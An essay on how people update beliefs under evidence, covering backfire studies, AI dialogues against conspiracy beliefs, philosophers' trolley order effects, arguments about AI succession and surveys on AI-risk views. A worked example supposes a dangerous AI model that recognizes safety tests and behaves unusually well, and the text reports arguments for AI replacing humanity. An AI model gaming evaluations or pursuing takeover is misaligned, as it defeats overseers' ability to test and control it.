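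People who read two reports supporting the view that the death penalty deters crime ended up about one point more convinced of it than people who read two reports against it. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Their support for the death penalty itself changed less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. The smaller figure could easily be chance. Opponents had started close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for evidence against the death penalty to move them.

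The 118 people who read one report of each kind went through almost the same procedure as the participants in the 1979 experiment. When Guess and Coppock asked them how their views had changed, supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favor of the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points against it, on the old scale from −8 to 8. They also judged the studies with as much bias as the Stanford students had. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points better than the other one, while opponents rated it 2.8 points worse.

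Biased assimilation replicates well, but it is a poor guide to how far evidence moves people. Omar could call the report of a self-copying model sloppy and still privately raise his estimate, so someone who has only heard him complain can't tell whether he has hardened.

Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three, 23 of their 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and they found no backlash among people with extreme views either. But the gun control experiment hints that commitment matters. Some participants read that states with stricter gun laws have more gun crime. This lowered the share who supported stricter laws by about 16 percentage points among people who thought the issue moderately important, but by only about one point among those who thought it more important.

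We would expect this if people who care about an issue have hardened. But participants weren't assigned to care about gun control, and the survey took place during a heated national debate, so those who cared most had probably heard similar claims many times. Like the experienced auditor with Beta(20, 80), they may have already seen enough evidence to justify a small update.

### The backfire effect

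A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Many people took this to mean that correcting a political opponent is counterproductive.

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any issue. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. In an earlier version with 36 topics, described by Poynter (2016), Wood and Porter found backfire only on Iraqi weapons, and it disappeared when they simplified the correction's wording.

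The findings in Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) are harder to reconcile with this. Participants argued against unwelcome claims about gun control and affirmative action, accepted welcome ones uncritically and chose sources that shared their views when they could. Their attitudes then became more extreme, especially among those with the strongest initial views. Taber and Lodge measured attitudes twice, so they didn't rely on people's memories of how they had changed. But part of the polarization came from people choosing what to read, which changes the evidence they receive as well as how they respond to it.

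Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from many randomized experiments that people with opposing views usually move a small amount in the same direction in response to the same message. In one experiment, 860 members of the public and 518 policy professionals were each randomly assigned to read or not read a US senator's opinion piece supporting a flat tax. On a 7-point scale, the piece moved Republicans in the public sample by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among the professionals, the effects were 0.52 for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans in the public sample and 58% among Democrats, but less than half remained among the professionals.

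People who work on policy for a living changed their views about half as much and kept less of the change. Years of stating their views may have made them more resistant. They may also have already known the arguments for a flat tax and learned little from the senator. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because professional experience brings both rehearsal and knowledge.

The failure to find backfire also doesn't rule out hardening, which is a much weaker claim. If evidence against catastrophe should lower Ruth's estimate of its probability from 20% to 8%, hardening might mean that her estimate falls only to 13%. A researcher looking for backfire would record either drop as successful persuasion, because only a rise above 20% would count as backfire.

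### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether evidence can change minds, because believers have often defended them for years and can explain away almost anything as part of the plot. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then discuss it with an AI system that used facts to argue against it. Belief fell substantially, with effects of d = 0.79 and 1.15 in two experiments, and the drop persisted two months later.

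Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why. They ran two further experiments with 2,193 people, all of whom began at or above the midpoint of a belief scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the first, the usual conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI still said the theory was false, but used analogies and appeals to feeling.

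The second experiment included a control group who talked with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Their belief fell by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.6 points after the full conversation and 11.8 after a single message written for that person. About 23% of the people who had the full conversation crossed from the "true" side of the scale to the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The 13-point difference between the full conversation and the control was d = 0.88, which sounds larger partly because the researchers admitted only believers, whose first answers were all fairly high and so didn't vary much.

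If a single person fell from 80.5% to 65.9%, her odds would roughly halve. Whether that is enough depends on how strong the AI's evidence was. If the evidence had a likelihood ratio of one tenth, which seems modest for the best case against many conspiracy theories, her sensitivity would be only about 0.33. The experiments show that believers respond to evidence, but can't show that they respond as much as they should.

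Beliefs that mattered a lot to people were probably somewhat harder to change. In the second experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points relative to the control group among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world, and by 14.7 points among the rest. That difference could be due to chance. When most of a person's friends and family agreed with the theory, the conversation still lowered belief by about 7 points.

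The results for people who had already defended their theory bear more directly on rehearsal. Participants who reported hearing more opposing arguments, or discussing their theory with people who disagreed, did not seem more resistant. Those who thought the opposing arguments were weak did change their views less. This looks a little like McGuire's inoculation, in which resisting a weak attack on a belief prepares a person to resist a stronger one. But these participants may have held theories with few good counterarguments, or been more dismissive from the start.

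Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether people changed their minds because they trusted a machine to be neutral. They told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. The label made no detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, while other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by 5. The study measured belief only right after the conversation, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from the 2024 experiments.

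An AI system arguing with someone who believes the moon landing was faked can explain why the flag seemed to wave. Someone arguing with Ruth about catastrophe in 2100 has much less evidence to cite. She might still respond well to a specific answer to one step of her scenario, such as a test showing that current models can't copy themselves, but general reassurance might hardly affect her.

### A prophecy that failed

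The most famous evidence that contrary facts strengthen belief comes from a small religious group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, said she received messages from beings on other planets. She predicted that a great flood would come on December 21, 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue her followers beforehand. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with hired observers, all pretending to be believers, and described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

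Neither the saucer nor the flood came. Before dawn Martin announced a new message that God had called off the disaster because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts. Festinger and his colleagues thought that people who had given up jobs and possessions for a belief would find it painful to abandon, and that winning converts would make it easier to keep. In a passage that Coppock quotes, they write that a committed believer will often emerge from such a failure "not only unshaken, but even more convinced".

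Even in the book's account, many of the followers who spent that night away from the group lost their faith or grew less sure. This suggests being with other followers mattered at least as much as commitment. The researchers also studied only one group, and their observers made up a sizable share of the people in the room.

Thomas Kelly's 2025 article, "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'", uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. Kelly found that the group had sought converts well before the prophecy failed. He writes that afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

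If Kelly is right, the book provides almost no evidence that failed predictions strengthen belief. It may still illustrate how people reinterpret a failure. Martin acknowledged that there had been no flood but reported a new message that presented its absence as a sign of the group's success. A person can give up a dated prediction and keep the worldview that produced it. Martin, for example, continued to report messages from spiritual beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra.

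### When moving apart is reasonable

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that two people can see the same evidence and end up further apart without either of them reasoning badly. It is reasonable to spend more time on a finding that doesn't fit what one knows. People who do this tend to find other explanations for the finding, and it supports a conclusion less strongly once they can see another good explanation. Two people who read the same pair of studies can therefore end up with different evidence, because each has found different flaws in them.

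But a person who knows she has checked only one of two studies should suspect that the other has flaws too. If Omar spends an hour on the report of a self-copying model and a minute on a reassuring one, he knows he would probably have found something wrong with the second if he had spent an hour on it. He can reasonably lower his opinion of the first report, but he should trust the second less than he would if an hour of checking had turned up no flaws.

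Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that two people's beliefs can move further apart after they see the same evidence, even if they agree on how it came about and follow Bayes' rule exactly. This can happen when the meaning of the evidence depends on something else they disagree about.

Suppose a new AI model gets a perfect score on a safety test. Ruth and Omar agree on how likely that is in each case:

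| | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe | Likelihood ratio for "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't recognize a test | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
| It can recognize a test | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

A safe model makes ordinary slips, so it gets a perfect score only 60% of the time. A dangerous model that knows it is being tested behaves unusually well. Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that the model can recognize a test, and Omar thinks there is a 10% chance. Both think this chance is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. For a dangerous model, they therefore expect a perfect score with these probabilities:

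- Ruth: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%
- Omar: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%

Dividing by 60% gives Ruth a likelihood ratio of 1.38 and Omar one of 0.45. If Ruth began by giving a 50% chance that this model is dangerous, her estimate rises to 58%. If Omar began at 10%, his falls to 5%. The same test result moved their estimates in opposite directions, though each has a sensitivity of exactly 1.

If a perfect score is bad news to Ruth, a score with a few slips must be good news, and by her own figures it would lower her estimate from 50% to 30%. If she would have found that score alarming as well, Bayes' rule can't justify her reaction to the perfect one. She must also respond to evidence about the point in dispute, which is whether the model could recognize tests. If she and Omar later learn that it couldn't, her estimate should fall from 58% to 25%, and his from 5% to 4%.

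The same principle creates a problem for any Bayesian who expects to polarize. If Ruth can predict that a month of reading both sides will leave her more worried on average, she should be more worried already. In his 2023 article "Rational Polarization", Kevin Dorst proposes a way around this for people who are unsure what their evidence supports. He compares looking for a flaw in an argument to completing a word from a few of its letters. Someone who finds a word knows there is one, but someone who finds nothing can't be sure whether she missed it. Finding a flaw is likewise clearer evidence than failing to find one. Dorst argues that the beliefs of people who search different arguments for flaws can therefore diverge predictably, even though each search can be expected to make them more accurate. He tested the idea on two groups using word puzzles, and their beliefs diverged as he had predicted.

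A word puzzle has a definite answer, but a supposed flaw in a study of AI may not be a flaw. People can convince themselves that they have found one, as the students who repeated the same objection seem to have done. All three accounts show only that careful reasoners could come to disagree more, not that people actually do so for these reasons. Given Guess and Coppock's results, there may not be much polarization to explain, at least within a single experiment.

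### Separating resistance from rehearsal

In nearly all of these experiments, people had formed their views before taking part. Harsh criticism of a study, or growing disagreement between two people, therefore isn't enough to show that rehearsing arguments made anyone more resistant to evidence.

*Just the Facts* comes close to testing whether writing out the case for a belief makes people less responsive to counterarguments. Before the conversation with the AI, everyone wrote about the conspiracy theory and then set out the evidence for it in more detail. Most people rated their belief after this second task, and a separate group rated it before. The group that rated first averaged 82.5 and the main comparison group 80.5, so setting out the evidence evidently didn't strengthen belief. But both groups had finished writing before the AI began to argue, so Costello and colleagues couldn't tell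 whether the writing made them less responsive.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to write either a long defense of their theory or an essay on something else before the AI began to argue with them. With around 350 people in each group, the experiment could probably detect a difference of about 5 points in how far belief fell, roughly a third of the drop the full conversation produced.

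## Philosophical positions and views on AI succession

Abstract philosophical positions might be especially hard to change because hardly any finding bears on them directly. A document can contradict a conspiracy theory, but it is harder to say what could contradict the view that a future without humans would be worthless, however capable its machines were. Philosophers are a good group to check because they explain, defend and repeat abstract positions for a living.

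### Two trolley cases in two orders

Philosophers have argued for decades about two imaginary cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar and reject pushing the man. The usual defense of these verdicts is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect.

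Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order. People condemned pushing in either order. They usually accepted flipping the switch if they read Switch first, but tended to condemn it if they read Push first. The order affected the philosophers' judgments as much as everyone else's.

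The order of the cases also seemed to affect which general principles philosophers endorsed. At the end, the researchers asked everyone about the Doctrine of the Double Effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The researchers had also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether bad luck can make someone more blameworthy. When both pairs came in the order that favored treating the cases differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics were hardly more consistent, at 62% and 29%. Everyone had read all the cases before answering, so only the order differed. Schwitzgebel suspects that many philosophers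 reached their verdicts partly because of the order and then chose a principle to justify them.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 philosophers and 921 other academics with graduate degrees. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is extremely bad, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Push moved by only 0.3 points, so the weaker intuition about Switch seems to have shifted toward the stronger one about Push.

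Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem were no less affected by the order of the cases. Specialists in ethics were no less affected either. Among them, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For half of the participants, the other case involved dropping a man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

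But the effect on the general principle didn't replicate. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. Only 66 of the philosophers were both unaware of the earlier research and tested under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few for a fair comparison. Philosophers' endorsement of a different principle, about harming people face to face, did depend somewhat on whether they had read about a push or a trapdoor. So there is good evidence that the order of cases can change philosophers' verdicts on those cases, but only mixed evidence that it changes which principles they endorse.

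If anything, these results suggest that abstract views are less resistant to change, since people who reported a settled opinion shifted for a reason that none of them would have defended. The experiments also hint at a commitment effect, because the first verdict constrained the second. But no participant received a new argument or fact, so the experiments don't show how people respond to either. A philosopher could easily get her view from whichever case her first teacher happened to describe, and still defend it against every objection for thirty years.

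### The same philosophers eleven years later

In their PhilPapers surveys, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers 30 standard questions in 2009 and again in 2020. For each view they calculated a swing, which is how much the view gained compared with the other answers to the same question. Among the people who answered both times, most swings were under two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers take this as some support for the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views.

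The small net change is weaker evidence that individuals kept their views than it looks, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Among these philosophers, support for physicalism about the mind went from 61.1% in 2009 to 59.3% in 2020, non-physicalism from 24.3% to 24.9%, and other answers from 14.6% to 15.8%. Those figures could result from as few as 1.8% of the group changing their answers, or as many as about 80% if most physicalists had switched and nearly as many others had replaced them. A figure of 80% is implausible, but the published percentages are consistent with both 5% and 25%. Measuring how often individuals changed their answers would require matching each person's responses from the two years.

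The largest swing in this group was on the trolley problem. The share who would switch fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, and the share who wouldn't rose from 6.2% to 10.7%. This may be an order effect rather than a real change of mind, because the 2020 survey added the footbridge case (also called Push). Among philosophers who wouldn't push, 84% would switch if they met the footbridge second, but only 67% if they met it first. Among everyone who picked a side, support for switching was about 12 points lower when the footbridge came first. If half of the returning philosophers met it first, the new question alone would have lowered support by about six points, which is about as much as support fell among those who picked a side (from 92% to 86%).

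The trolley problem is unusual in showing an order effect. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions, such as the pair on personal identity and teleportation, and found no reliable order effects.

Even if matched answers showed that very few philosophers changed their minds, that wouldn't show hardening. A philosopher in her fifties has probably already heard most of the arguments about physicalism, so she may have met few new ones between the surveys, and nobody recorded what she read in that time.

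### Whether distance makes a view steadier

Most people imagine AI succession as far off. Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Flexibility and Consistency in Evaluative Responding*, argue that distance should make people's evaluations more consistent. People acting here and now need to respond to details, so they reach for a thumbtack when hanging a poster but recoil from one on the sidewalk. When they plan for a distant time or place, they can't know the details and do better to rely on what stays the same across situations. Ledgerwood and colleagues propose that people do this by thinking about distant things, including improbable events, more abstractly.

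Ledgerwood and Trope also published experiments with Shelly Chaiken in 2010. When people considered a policy that would start soon, their opinions shifted toward those of a stranger they expected to talk to. When the policy lay further in the future, the stranger had less influence and people's opinions followed the values they had reported earlier. But two years later, Ledgerwood and Shannon Callahan found that distance made people conform more to the views of their group, as described in *Psychological distance enhances conformity to group norms* (Bownds, 2012). Perhaps people treat one stranger's opinion as a passing detail but their group's consensus as something lasting. If so, someone thinking about succession in the year 2300 would rely on her principles and on what her friends generally believe, and the person she is talking to would have little influence on her.

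Later evidence has cast doubt on the proposed explanation. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly, using data from 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories. Participants chose between two descriptions of an action. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or the more abstract "securing the house". Distance in time had an effect of d = 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment, and distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55. Making an event less likely had an effect of 0.03. Social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly, but that result disappeared when the researchers allowed for how positive the descriptions sounded.

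Calderon and colleagues didn't test whether distant views are more consistent, so the results of the 2010 experiments could be right for some other reason. But we should be reluctant to assume that people update slowly about succession because it is remote. The experiments also didn't measure hardening. Ignoring a stranger's opinion about a policy is often sensible, because it is usually weak evidence.

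### Welcoming a successor

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to equal and then exceed human intelligence. He described them as humanity's children, who would work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes as we faded away. Parents don't usually count it as a defeat when their children outlive them and do things they couldn't. Moravec thought that if we value our knowledge and curiosity rather than our genes, then machines that carry that knowledge and curiosity further are our descendants.

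The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, puts more weight on inevitability. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggests viewing AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and meeting it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also opposes centralized control of AI based on fear. At an event covered in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" and expected it to take several decades.

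Sutton argued that succession is inevitable in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity or could impose one plan on it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He allows that the successors might be enhanced humans instead of AI systems. Each step is plausible, but none concerns whether the result would be good. The Sun will destroy the Earth, and people don't have to feel proud of that just because it is inevitable. Even if succession is certain, people might still influence when it happens and what kind of system takes over.

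Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, would welcome succession only under certain conditions. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He doubts that a careless race would produce such a system, so he supports international coordination on AI, as do many people who fear succession.

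The philosopher Derek Shiller made the most uncompromising argument for AI succession in a 2017 article, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement". He argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires only a small sacrifice from us. If we could create artificial beings with far better lives than ours, he concludes, we should arrange for our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. Many readers will take the conclusion as a reason to reject a premise, which is legitimate, but they need to decide which premise to give up.

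### Rejecting succession as a loss or a wrong

One worry is that nobody would be there to enjoy the future. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society of enormous technical achievement in which no one is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. An AI system could outperform people at everything, including writing about its feelings, without feeling anything. Faggella would agree that such a future is a disaster. He and Bostrom may agree about what is valuable and disagree only about how likely we are to get it.

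Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile" that even conscious successors could waste the future. He argued that what people care about has many parts, and that losing one could ruin the rest. For example, a mind that cared about pleasant experiences but never got bored might find the best one and repeat it forever. His concern is that most possible successors would lack things we care about unless somebody had managed to build those things in, not that they would be machines.

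The moral philosopher Bernard Williams made a different kind of objection in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens, not AIs, who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought a person could reasonably refuse to side with them, because people don't need a cosmic justification to care about human beings in particular. Someone who agrees with Williams can say to Moravec that being impressed by a successor is no reason to make way for it. Critics object that racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind. Williams answered that loyalty to humanity is different, partly because "it's a human being" already works as a reason in ordinary life, whereas racists usually feel they need to invent some further justification.

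A more practical objection, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that billions of people are alive now, most of them want to go on living and want their children to have a future, and nobody has asked them. Replacing them by force would wrong them even if the successors had wonderful lives. This objection applies fully to a sudden takeover, but only partly to the gradual retirement Moravec imagined, in which people live out comfortable lives before fading away.

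People might also judge these cases differently depending on which they read first, as they do with trolley problems. Someone who starts with Moravec's picture of machines as humanity's grown-up children may be more forgiving of a later story in which machines push humanity aside, while someone who starts with Williams's aliens may be suspicious of Moravec's machines. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

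### Three kinds of premise

A typical argument for welcoming succession combines claims that answer to quite different evidence:

| Premise | What should change someone's mind about it | What shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Value: a future is good if minds flourish in it, whether or not they are human | New cases and arguments, or learning that one's judgment came from the order of the cases | A benchmark score |
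| Empirical: the AI systems that replace us will be minds that can flourish | Findings about how such systems work, and better theories of consciousness | How soon they will arrive |
| Forecast: AI systems will replace us | Trends in what AI can do, and whether governments can agree on limits and enforce them | Whether the successors would be happy |

Suppose Ruth accepts the value premise and Omar agrees with Williams. Each gives a future run by humans a value of 100, and a future run by AI a value of zero if the successors aren't conscious. If they are conscious, Ruth values that future at 120, but Omar values it at only 20 because he thinks humanity's survival matters in itself. Both think there is a 60% chance that the successors would be conscious. Ruth therefore values succession at 0.6 × 120 = 72 and Omar at 0.6 × 20 = 12, so both oppose it because they value a future run by humans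 more.

Then they learn of a finding that is four times as probable if such systems are conscious as if they aren't. Each raises their probability that the systems are conscious from 60% to about 86%. Ruth now values succession at 103 and barely welcomes it. Omar's figure rises to 17, and he is as opposed as ever. Both have a sensitivity to evidence of exactly 1, but an interviewer who asked only whether succession would be good would conclude that Ruth is open-minded and Omar is dogmatic. Omar's verdict didn't change because it never depended on whether the systems are conscious.

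A researcher measuring hardening here should therefore ask about the empirical premise or the forecast, not the overall verdict. Omar did nothing wrong by keeping a value after reading a benchmark result. If he had agreed that the result was strong and still said 60%, that would be a reason to suspect hardening.

In practice, people don't say which of their premises are values and which are empirical claims. Omar might say that a machine's life could never matter, which sounds like a value. But if his reason is that only living brains can feel, he is relying on a claim about how the world works, and evidence could in principle count against it. One test is to ask whether he would still object if he were certain that the machine had a mental life as rich as his own. If he wouldn't, his objection rested on the empirical claim.

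He might also switch reasons when one is challenged. For years he might say that AI successors would be worthless because they can't feel, and then, when the evidence for that weakens, say that his objection never depended on feeling and that humanity matters for its own sake. Both positions are respectable, and he may sincerely have held both. But if he finds a new reason every time an old one fails, evidence can no longer change his verdict, even though he responds fairly to each finding. Asking him beforehand how much of his opposition depends on each reason would help show whether he held both all along or adopted the second because the first failed.

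The same thing can happen to someone who welcomes succession. Sutton expects it within several decades. If people still run everything after that, his timing will have been wrong, but a follower could say that succession is only late. Almost no amount of human control could disprove the claim that succession is inevitable, because that claim has no deadline. An effective and lasting treaty among all the countries able to build advanced AI would be direct evidence against the first step of Sutton's argument.

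### Evidence about minds

The empirical premise is the hardest to separate from philosophy. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of the philosophers who answered accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it. Only 3% thought any AI system of the time was conscious. New findings about AI should change these opinions, but how much depends on what a person thinks consciousness is.

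Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything organized in the right way would have a mind, whatever it is made of. About a third of those who answered the survey's question on consciousness were functionalists. Others identify conscious states with particular brain states. If researchers found that an AI system combines and shares information internally much as a human brain does, a functionalist might assign this finding a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of consciousness, while someone who thinks only brains can be conscious might assign it a ratio close to 1. The second person would barely change her mind, which would be correct given her view.

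A language model's descriptions of its own feelings are weaker evidence of consciousness than they may seem, because companies train models on human writing, which is full of such descriptions. Suppose a model would produce convincing descriptions of pain 95% of the time if it were conscious and 90% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so someone who started at 20% should move to 21%. A person whose view barely changes after reading such descriptions isn't necessarily resistant to evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the descriptions matched independent measurements of the model's internal states in ways it couldn't have copied from human writing.

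People who want to keep believing that AI could never be conscious can nearly always find a theory of consciousness that makes the latest finding irrelevant, and people who want to believe it could be conscious can find one that makes the same finding decisive. Someone who adopts a new theory soon after an inconvenient result has probably not been following the evidence. Asking people what their theory predicts before the findings come in guards against this.

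### No direct test

Apparently nobody has tested whether rehearsing a view on AI succession makes people respond less to later evidence about it. Researchers could easily adapt the two-stage experiment on views about AI catastrophe to test this. Participants would argue that AI successors would be worthy heirs or empty imitations, then read a finding about how an AI system works and estimate the chance that such systems are conscious. The researchers would also ask them how good or bad succession would be, mainly to see how closely their answers follow their estimates of consciousness.

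Until someone does this, the trolley experiments provide indirect evidence on part of the question. They make it unlikely that training in philosophy, or a feeling of having a settled opinion, protects people's judgments about succession from arbitrary influences. They don't show how people respond to evidence, because no fact about the world would settle whether to push the man, whereas much of the dispute about succession depends on facts, including whether the successors would feel anything and whether people could stop them from taking over.

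## How people respond to arguments and debate about AI risk

Researchers have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is before and after a public talk, a short reading or two months of debate. They didn't assign anyone to rehearse a position, so none of these studies directly tests whether rehearsal hardens resistance to evidence. But each study included people who had been thinking or arguing about AI risk for years. If rehearsal does harden resistance, their estimates should have been among the hardest to change.

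### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers to an anonymous survey before and after the event.

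The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift (percentage points) |
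|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People more familiar with the topic changed their estimates less, which looks like hardening, and the trend is too strong to attribute to chance. Initial estimates didn't vary reliably with familiarity, so the comparison can be made by assuming that everyone started at about 50%. The newcomers' rise of 12 points then multiplies the odds by about 1.6, and the 3-point rise among people who knew a great deal multiplies them by about 1.13. If everyone had received equally strong evidence, the people who knew a great deal would have been only a quarter as sensitive to it as the newcomers.

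But people who already knew the arguments had less to learn from hearing them again. That would produce the same trend without any hardening, and it seems the most likely explanation for most of it.

The talk also mostly supported what the audience already believed. The contrary evidence came from Kestin, who asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human data. If years of worrying had hardened people against reassurance, his objections should have had little effect on the experts. Yet none of the experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the objections. This is very weak evidence because there were only ten experts, and two people each dropping one range could account for the whole four-point fall.

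The familiarity ratings may also be unreliable because people gave them only after the event, when they were asked how much they had heard about the arguments "before today". People impressed by the talk may have felt that they had known little until then, while those left unmoved may have decided that they had heard it all before. In that case, the shift would partly explain the ratings, rather than the reverse.

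The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. Anonymity would have reduced the social pressure to agree with the speaker but probably didn't remove it. Newcomers may have felt that pressure most because they had no settled view.

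Soares was also the speaker whose persuasiveness the survey measured, and Kestin was the moderator. Their stake in the result doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they published all the results, including the fall among experts. But they had no comparison group, so they can't show how much people's answers would have changed after an hour on another subject or after hearing a skeptic.

Changes in confidence are a better hint of hardening than changes in the estimates. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and by 0.80 among people with little prior familiarity. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and the survey described the top answer as a "firm, unchangeable view". Some people became more confident without changing their estimate, like someone whose belief moves from Beta(2, 8) to Beta(20, 80). Both distributions have a mean of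 20%, but new evidence would shift the second one less.

Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But people could become more confident either because they learned something or because a good speaker swayed them. To find out whether the new confidence made anyone less responsive to evidence, the researchers would have needed a second stage with reassuring news and a randomly chosen comparison group.

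### Four short readings

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Most were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and then rated the statements again.

In one passage, the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the worry that AI systems will pursue goals we don't want. In another, Bill Joy warned about dangerous technologies in general, and in a third, Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention extinction or human-level AI.

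People who read an alarming scenario or an ordinary news article became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The two texts had similar effects. Field sees this resistance to changing their views as support for the idea that experts hold two coherent and robust worldviews, and suggests people may be defensive about them.

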